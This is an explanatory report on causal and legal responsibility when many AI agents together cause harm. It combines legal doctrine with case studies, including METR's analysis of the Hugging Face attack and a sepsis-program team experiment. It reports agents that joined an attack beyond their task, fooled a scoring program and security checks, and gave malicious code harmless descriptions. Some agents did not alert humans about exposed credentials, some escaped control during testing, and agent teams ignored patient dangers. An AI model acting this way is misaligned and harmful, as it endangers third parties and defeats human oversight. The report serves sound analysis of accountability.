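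The same tests could help separate the model's effect from that of its surroundings. GPT-5.6 Sol agents also joined the attack, so the behaviour was not unique to the internal model. Impossible tasks and a shared repository may have mattered more than which model OpenAI used. Running other models in the same conditions would measure this, which matters in practice now that the incident has led to a lawsuit.

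If OpenAI's logs had no independent witnesses of the kind HANSARD requires, HANSARD's scale would rate everything METR found as E0, a hypothesis to investigate. That rating seems too low for findings about who wrote the messages, since METR's tracing succeeded 99 times out of 100, but about right for claims about which agents were decisive.

### Whether the agents divided the work to escape blame

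Attribution laundering requires an intention to hide who was responsible, and METR found little sign of one in the attack. The attack did resemble laundering in how it was organized. Hundreds of largely interchangeable agents took part, coordinators passed work down through several levels, and removing almost any one agent would probably have changed little.

The main coordinator said it divided up the work because there were "too many duplicate efforts". METR also had an AI system classify the reasons given by 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. It found that 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 wanted solutions or records of earlier attempts, 25 mentioned an assignment or a division of labour, and 21 mentioned helping other agents. An agent could have several reasons, and METR did not check the classifications in detail.

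The agents tried to conceal some of what they did, mostly to fool the scoring program and get past automated security checks. They rarely reasoned about how to avoid detection by people, and that reasoning was weak, although a few agents gave malicious changes harmless-sounding descriptions. The agents' private reasoning is imperfect evidence of motive, and a scan by another AI model could have missed important examples. Still, the available evidence suggests that the agents spread the work around for efficiency, and none of it suggests that they did so to avoid blame.

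Many agents recognised that they were going beyond their task. One reasoned, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR's search found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. One of these agents had found exposed credentials and decided that reporting them was not part of its task.

### When nobody checks the whole

Agents can fail to take responsibility in this way even when their work is legitimate and they have nothing to hide. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, each with a project manager and eight programmers. The agents in each team ran on the same Claude model and shared a goal.

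In one task, agents working in a team or alone built a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, so the agents had to choose between safety and savings. With Claude Mythos Preview, the percentage of sepsis cases caught was about 59 points lower for the team's program than for the single agent's. The gap was about 35 points for two other models and 5 points or less for the remaining two.

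Srinivasan and colleagues used another model to read the transcripts and note whether anyone had tested the complete program, noticed that it would harm patients, and tried to fix it. Teams did all three less often than the single agent. The programmers concentrated on their own modules, and those who noticed a danger sometimes ignored it, explained it away or left it to somebody else. The single agent's advantage averaged 24 points across the five models. Adjusting for testing, noticing and trying to fix reduced it to 4 points, so these three behaviours accounted for 84% of the advantage.

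This adjustment is statistical, and the model that labelled the transcripts knew how each run had ended, which may have affected its labels. But an experimental change supports the same explanation. When the project manager made one programmer responsible for the safety of the whole program, with permission to change anyone's code, the teams' average score rose by 26 points. Adding a written safety specification brought the gain to 32 points. Group chats and peer review did not reliably help. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, teams also checked less, but less checking clearly explained the difference in safety for only one model. The experiments did not include models from other companies.

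A removal test would find no cause in such a team, because taking away one programmer who never checked the program would leave the result just as dangerous. A test could instead correct one agent's behaviour. If any one of the nine could have tested the program and fixed it, each failure to do so was a but-for cause of the harm. The synergy residual, calculated from corrections instead of removals, would be (1 − 9)/1 = −8, whereas laundering gives a value near 1.

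Such failures are also easy to miss in a sealed record. A test that nobody ran produces no message, no signature and no gap in the numbering. *AUDITA* can count an omission as a cause only if somebody had already registered a duty to act. Appointing a safety lead would create such a duty, and an investigator could then see from the record that the lead had not carried it out.

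## Legal and moral responsibility when no part was decisive

Courts dealt with redundant causes long before software agents existed. In the classic example, two people carelessly start separate fires, which merge and burn down a house that either fire alone would have destroyed. Under the but-for test, neither person is responsible, because the other's fire would have burned the house down anyway. Most courts reject this result. In the United States, the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law of civil wrongs, treats each fire as a cause.

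### The NESS test

In 1985 the legal scholar Richard Wright, building on earlier work by H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré, proposed a general test that gives this answer. A condition is a cause if it was a necessary element of a sufficient set (NESS), meaning a set of conditions that all existed and together were enough to produce the outcome. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (2023), Porter, Ryan and colleagues recommend the NESS test for harm involving AI and quote Wright's description of it as "applicable to the entire spectrum of causation cases".

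Suppose all five greenhouse devices signalled and any one signal was enough to open the vent. Under the but-for test, the timer's signal is not a cause of the crop's death, because the other four signals would still have opened the vent. NESS leaves those four out and considers a smaller set made up of the timer's signal, a working motor and the frost. Together these were enough to kill the crop, but the motor and the frost alone were not. The timer's signal is therefore a cause under NESS, and so is each of the other four by the same reasoning.

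Under the three-of-five rule, the timer and any two other devices form a sufficient set that needs the timer. On the water main, where 60 open valves are enough, any valve and 59 others form such a set, so all 100 valves are causes. The test can also handle unequal contributions. In Halpern's example of a polluted river, one company dumps 100 kilograms, another dumps 60, and 80 are enough to kill the fish. If we split the larger amount, 20 of the 100 kilograms are enough with the other company's 60, but not without them. The company that dumped 60 is therefore a cause, as it typically would be in law.

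A standby gateway that never signalled is not a cause, because a signal that did not occur can't belong to a sufficient set. But if the motor latched on the timer's signal and the gateway's arrived half a second later, the late signal also seems sufficient. Wright answers that a sufficient set must have actually produced the outcome, which the late signal did not. *AUDITA* makes the same distinction by discarding commands whose effects never arrived. It also proves that its causal test agrees with NESS whenever additional commands can't prevent the harm. The parity rule does not meet this condition.

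Under the NESS test, something either is a cause or is not, and very many things qualify, including the frost and the motor. Porter and colleagues accept this because they treat causation as a threshold for liability. Liability generally requires that the person was a cause (though an employer can be liable for an employee's act), and it also requires that further conditions hold.

### When nobody knows whose act it was

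The grower can apply the NESS test only if she knows which signals reached the motor. Claimants often know that one of several wrongdoers caused the harm, but not which one.

If wrongdoers acted together, the claimant doesn't have to know which of them caused the harm. American law makes a person liable for someone else's wrongful act if the two followed a common plan, even a tacit one, or if the person knowingly gave substantial help or encouragement. In one California case, three hunters shot at a waterbird in the direction of a man, and one bullet killed him. Two had taken turns with the gun that fired it. The third had used a different gun, but an appeals court held that he might still be liable for encouraging the others.

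Even without a plan, the burden of proof can shift to the defendants. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired towards a third man, and a shot hit his eye. He could not prove who had fired it, so California's Supreme Court held each hunter liable for the whole loss unless he could prove that the shot was not his.

The same court considered a much larger group of possible defendants in *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980). Judith Sindell had a malignant tumour, which she blamed on DES, a synthetic hormone that her mother had taken to prevent miscarriage. About 200 companies had made DES from an identical formula. DES can take more than a decade to cause disease, and by then neither she nor the companies could tell whose pills her mother had taken. Justice Stanley Mosk, writing for a 4–3 majority, rejected the claim that the companies had acted in concert. They had relied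 on each other's tests and marketing, but firms in any industry do that. The rule from *Summers* did not apply either, because the company that made the pills might not be among the few she had sued.

The majority created a new rule, market-share liability. Sindell no longer had to prove which company made the pills, but she had to sue companies that together had sold a substantial share of the DES her mother might have taken. Each company would pay damages in proportion to its market share unless it could prove that it had not made those pills. One company had already left the case by showing that it did not make DES until after Sindell was born.

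Dividing damages by market share works out roughly right over many cases. If a company sold 20% of the drug and 1,000 women suffered equal injuries, it probably caused about 200 of them, and paying 20% of all 1,000 claims costs it the same as paying those 200 in full. In any one case, though, there is an 80% chance that the company did not cause the injury. The majority in effect accepted a rule that was accurate only on average. Justice Frank Richardson objected in his dissent that tort law had always required a match between a particular defendant's conduct and a particular plaintiff's injury.

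English law relaxed the test differently in *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002). Several employers in succession had negligently exposed workers to asbestos, and the workers developed mesothelioma, a cancer of the lining of the lungs. Doctors could not tell which employer's fibres had started the disease. If two employers were equally likely to be the cause, neither was more than 50% likely, so an ordinary claim would fail against both. The House of Lords held that a worker had to prove only that each employer had materially increased the risk. Unlike the DES companies, every employer in *Fairchild* had exposed the claimant. The Lords later limited each employer's liability to its share of the risk, but in 2006 Parliament restored liability for the whole loss in mesothelioma cases.

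These rules can give very different results. Suppose a claimant loses 100,000, and companies A, B and C account for 50%, 30% and 20% of the sales or exposure. C has closed, so the claimant sues only A and B.

| Rule | What the claimant can recover |
|---|---|
| ordinary but-for proof | nothing, because neither A nor B is more than 50% likely to be the cause |
| concerted action by all three | 100,000 from either A or B |
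| *Summers* | probably nothing, because a possible culprit is missing |
| market share, as California courts now apply it | 50,000 from A and 30,000 from B |
| *Fairchild*, for mesothelioma since 2006 | 100,000 from either A or B |

Dividing liability by market share would work poorly for AI agents because it assumes that the products are equally dangerous. Suppose two companies each supplied half of a group of agents, and one company's agents tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs, as Mythos 5 did in AISI's simulations, while the other's did so in 8%. The first company's agents would make 88% of the attempts, but the company would bear only half the liability.

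### People who act in between

When Rosa opened the vent because of a false text, her act came between the program's message and the loss. Hart and Honoré argued that a free, deliberate and informed act by another person usually breaks the chain of causation. English criminal law took this view in *R v Kennedy* (2007), where a man handed a prepared syringe of heroin to another adult, who injected himself and died. The House of Lords held that the supplier had not caused the injection, because the user chose it freely and knew what it was.

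The chain of causation does not break if the person in between does not know the facts. In an 1840 case, *R v Michael*, a mother who wanted her baby dead gave the nurse a bottle of laudanum and called it medicine. The nurse left it on the mantelpiece, and a five-year-old gave the baby a fatal dose. The mother was guilty of murder, even though the poison had not reached the baby in the way she planned. Lawyers call such a person in between an innocent agent and treat them much like a tool. Rosa believed the text, so she resembles the child. If she had known about the frost and opened the vent to spite the grower, a criminal court would probably treat the loss as her own doing.

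Civil law more readily holds a person liable for an earlier step in the causal chain. If a contractor had a duty to keep intruders away from a vent but left it unlocked, an intruder's deliberate act doesn't excuse the contractor, because the duty covered that very risk.

Innocent agency also requires a guilty party behind the agent. An AI program can't be that party because, as Porter and colleagues note, AI systems are not legal persons and can't be liable for anything. If the grower's rival told the program to deceive Rosa, the rival used both the program and Rosa as instruments. But if the program invented the lie while pursuing a harmless goal, perhaps nobody had the intention the crime requires. The grower would then have to sue the program's supplier or operator and show that it should have foreseen and prevented such behaviour.

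### The problem of many hands

A legal claim over a program may involve dozens of people who built, tested, sold and configured it. The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this "the problem of many hands" in 1980. He was writing about governments, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is hard, even in principle, to say who is morally responsible for it. He argued for judging each official by what that person did, knew and could have done, rather than blaming whoever is at the top or blaming everyone collectively.

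Helen Nissenbaum applied the idea to computing in 1996. One of her examples was the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programmers, engineers, managers and hospital staff had all contributed. She identified three further barriers to accountability: people accept bugs as inevitable, they blame the computer, and software companies claim ownership of their products while disclaiming liability for them. Her remedies included clearer standards of care and strict liability, which does not require proof of fault.

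Porter and colleagues think confusion about the word "responsible" makes the problem worse. They separate causing something, having a role with duties, being legally liable and being morally responsible. People who confuse the first meaning with the last tend to blame the nearest human, as in Elish's "moral crumple zone". NHS England, by contrast, has advised people who investigate patient safety incidents not to use the word "cause" at all, because it is associated with blame. Porter and colleagues reply that nobody can understand how an injury happened without talking about causes.

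When many parties contributed to a harm, each can argue in court that its own contribution made no difference. Sardianos and colleagues suggest answering this defence with a high synergy residual, as positive evidence that the parties' agents caused the harm in combination. This evidence would still not show which of the parties had a duty to prevent the harm.

### Responsibility for the gap

Another approach is to ask who could have ensured that somebody would be accountable. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) starts from the strict principle that an agent is responsible for a bad outcome only if it could have prevented that outcome whatever the others did later. Suppose two factories share a river, and 15 kilograms of pollutant will kill the fish. If each factory has 10 kilograms and both dump it, both are responsible, because either could have saved the fish by holding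 back. If each has 20 kilograms and both dump it, neither is responsible, because the other's pollutant alone would have killed the fish.

Now let factory A decide first and factory B decide after seeing what A did, with 20 kilograms each.

| A dumps | B dumps | Fish | Who could have guaranteed their survival? |
|---|---|---|---|
| no | no | live | |
| no | yes | die | B |
| yes | no | die | nobody |
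| yes | yes | die | nobody |

The last two rows show a responsibility gap, because neither A nor B is responsible for the fish's deaths. A could not guarantee their survival, since B might have dumped anyway, and by B's turn the fish were doomed. But A could have prevented the gap by holding back, because then either the fish would have lived or B would have been responsible for their deaths. Jiang and Naumov therefore call A second-order responsible. They compare this to a conference paper that nobody reviews. Any reviewer the chair assigned is responsible for the missing review, but if the chair assigned nobody, the chair is responsible for the lack of a responsible person.

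With three such factories acting in turn, there can be a responsibility gap at the second order too. If A dumps first, A is third-order responsible. When any one factory can do the damage, as here, the first to dump is always responsible. Jiang and Naumov prove that when n agents each act once, in sequence, and know what the earlier ones did, somebody is always responsible at order n or below. For five operators who each controlled one greenhouse device, five orders would therefore be enough. Determining whether a lower order is enough is computationally hard, and the worst-case complexity class rises with each additional order.

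The result depends on the sequence of decisions. If both factories decide at the same moment, A can't prevent the gap by holding back, because B might dump alone. B could not have guaranteed the fish's survival either, since it didn't know what A would do. The gap then stays open at every order. The same is true of the 100 valves if the farms open them without seeing each other's choices. Designers can sometimes impose a sequence, as traffic rules do by requiring one driver to give way.

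The main alternative is to hold a group responsible. If A holds back and then B and C both dump, B and C together could have saved the fish, so they share the blame. Jiang and Naumov warn that each may then blame the other, and prefer their own approach, which holds only B responsible. That makes one party accountable, but C escapes blame despite also dumping 20 kilograms. Group responsibility seems fairer for dividing a clean-up bill.

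### A gap or an abundance

The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that learning machines create a responsibility gap of another kind. Their makers and users can't fully predict or control what they will do, so nobody meets the usual conditions for blame. Maximilian Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, argues instead that an abundance of people are responsible for AI harms.

Kiener's argument begins with a careful lorry driver who, through bad luck, runs over a child. The driver is not to blame, but it would be appalling for him to say that the accident had nothing to do with him. Kiener builds on John Gardner's idea that when we fail to do what we had reason to do, that same reason then supports doing the next best thing. The driver had an obligation to avoid hitting people. Having failed, he owes the family an explanation, and perhaps an apology. Kiener calls this strict moral answerability.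 It requires only that a person caused the harm and had an obligation to guard against harm of that kind.

When applied to AI, this view can make engineers, testers, regulators, designers and users all answerable at once. If an engineer's software and an owner's settings would each have crashed a self-driving car on its own, both people are fully answerable, because a second cause excuses neither of them. A backup that never acted makes nobody answerable, so on this view the standby gateway's operator owes no explanation for the frost, although the Shapley value would assign the gateway half of the effect. When each of two contributions was necessary, Kiener says that both people must still answer, but how strongly depends on what causation is. Each contributes less than someone whose act was enough alone if causing something means supplying the force behind it, but more if it means making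 a difference.

The two sides disagree less than the terms "gap" and "abundance" suggest. Matthias's gap concerns blame, which requires control and foresight, while Kiener's abundance concerns a duty to explain, which doesn't. A hundred people might owe the victim an explanation while none of them deserves punishment. Kiener accepts that the abundance is hard to deal with in practice.

### Separating duty, breach, causation and harm

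Negligence law handles many contributors by applying several tests to each, and *AUDITA* copies this structure. For each party, it reports which duties applied, whether the party broke them, whether its conduct contributed to the outcome, and how bad the outcome was. To find breaches, it compares conduct with both a written specification and what a reasonable agent would do.

Reporting breach and cause separately shows cases that a single verdict would hide. If the contractor carelessly left a side door open on the night of the frost, but the cold came in only through the vent, the system reports a breach that had no effect. The reverse finding, a cause without a breach, cleared Rosa when the program made her report decisive. The designers intend these findings to inform a court's decision and do not claim to divide legal liability.

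A standard that judges a party only by its own signed messages, its required actions and the inputs it received has a proven limit. If people or programs can follow every rule and still be wrong, the standard cannot both clear everyone who followed their duties (soundness) and catch everyone whose wrong output caused the harm (completeness).

Suppose a forecasting program follows its approved procedure, honestly predicts a mild night, and so causes the vent to open. A sound standard must clear the program, but a complete one must catch it. To catch every such error without condemning correct forecasts, an auditor would have to work out which forecasts were wrong, which means solving the forecasting problem itself. *AUDITA* adopts a sound standard and lets honest errors pass. Strict liability does the opposite, because it can make the supplier pay without a finding that anyone broke a rule.

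### European law in December 2026

The EU's AI Act deals mainly with evidence. High-risk systems must be able to record events automatically, and their providers must report serious incidents, including ones the system caused only indirectly. A provider must report once it has established a causal link or a reasonable likelihood of one, and normally within 15 days of learning of the incident. Before it tells the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later investigation of the causes, which helps keep a replay possible. Safety components in a public water supply count as high-risk, but the greenhouse program probably would not.

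The Act originally applied these duties to most high-risk systems from August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, until as late as August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. An investigator therefore has to check which date applies to a particular system. Sardianos and colleagues add that the Act assumes an operator who controls its own logs. When agents from several organisations cause harm together, each organisation may hold only part of the record.

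The Commission also proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022, but withdrew it in 2025. Under it, courts would have presumed a causal link between a defendant's fault and an AI system's output if the claimant met certain conditions. The claimant would still have had to prove that the output led to the damage. The grower could therefore have used the presumption to connect a supplier's carelessness to the "open" signal, but not to show that this signal mattered when four others were enough.

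The revised Product Liability Directive became law and covers products that come onto the EU market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI, as a product, and claimants do not have to prove fault. Courts must presume a causal link if the product was defective and the damage is of a kind that typically results from that defect. They can also presume a defect, a causal link or both if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that whatever is to be presumed is likely. The manufacturer can rebut either presumption.

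Under two other rules in the directive, a victim can recover all of the damage from any one of several companies liable for it, and a company can't reduce what it owes because a third party also contributed. But the directive does not define causation. If five defective devices from five makers each sent a signal that was enough to open the vent, national courts would have to decide whether a maker could rebut the presumption by showing that the vent would have opened anyway. The grower couldn't use the directive to claim for her crop in any case, because it excludes property used only for work.

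### California's case against OpenAI

On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the July attack on Hugging Face. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that Bonta wants a judge to order changes to the company's practices and make it give up any profits from those practices. The attorney general's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on the state's laws against unfair competition and public nuisance.

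Bonta acknowledges that hundreds of agents took part, but he calls the result "OpenAI's attack" and traces it to the company's decisions rather than to any decisive agent. He alleges that it was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI tested models it knew to be dangerous in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and that it was the predictable result of a culture that put growth before safety. This approach is the legal counterpart of removing the whole source. It avoids the question of whether any one agent or coordinator made the difference, which METR could not answer.

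The allegations raise a different causal question, about what would have happened if OpenAI had taken more care. According to the Attorney General of California, the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the attack that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only when Hugging Face reported it days later. If better isolation and closer monitoring would each have stopped the attack, both failures are ordinary but-for causes. The court would have to decide whether either precaution would have worked, and replays under stricter conditions could provide evidence.

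The two legal claims require different amounts of causal proof. California can win an unfair-competition claim over misleading safety promises without proving that the promises caused anyone a loss. To win a public-nuisance claim, it generally has to show that the defendant's conduct was a substantial factor in creating the problem. Since January 2026, state law has also barred a defendant that developed or used an AI system from defending against a claim for harm by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The defendant can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

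OpenAI replied that the suit seems to single it out for a challenge that every major AI company has identified. Boone reports that it also pointed to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July. Bonta alleges that the company has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Such a pattern would be relevant to whether the attack was foreseeable, but would not show what caused it.

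Four days earlier, four nonprofit groups had sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX in a single lawsuit. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) describes incidents in which different companies' agents acted without human control, including an attempt to hack a university library and a false report to the Philadelphia police. Unlike Sindell, the groups seek a court order rather than damages, so the court has no loss to divide by market share.
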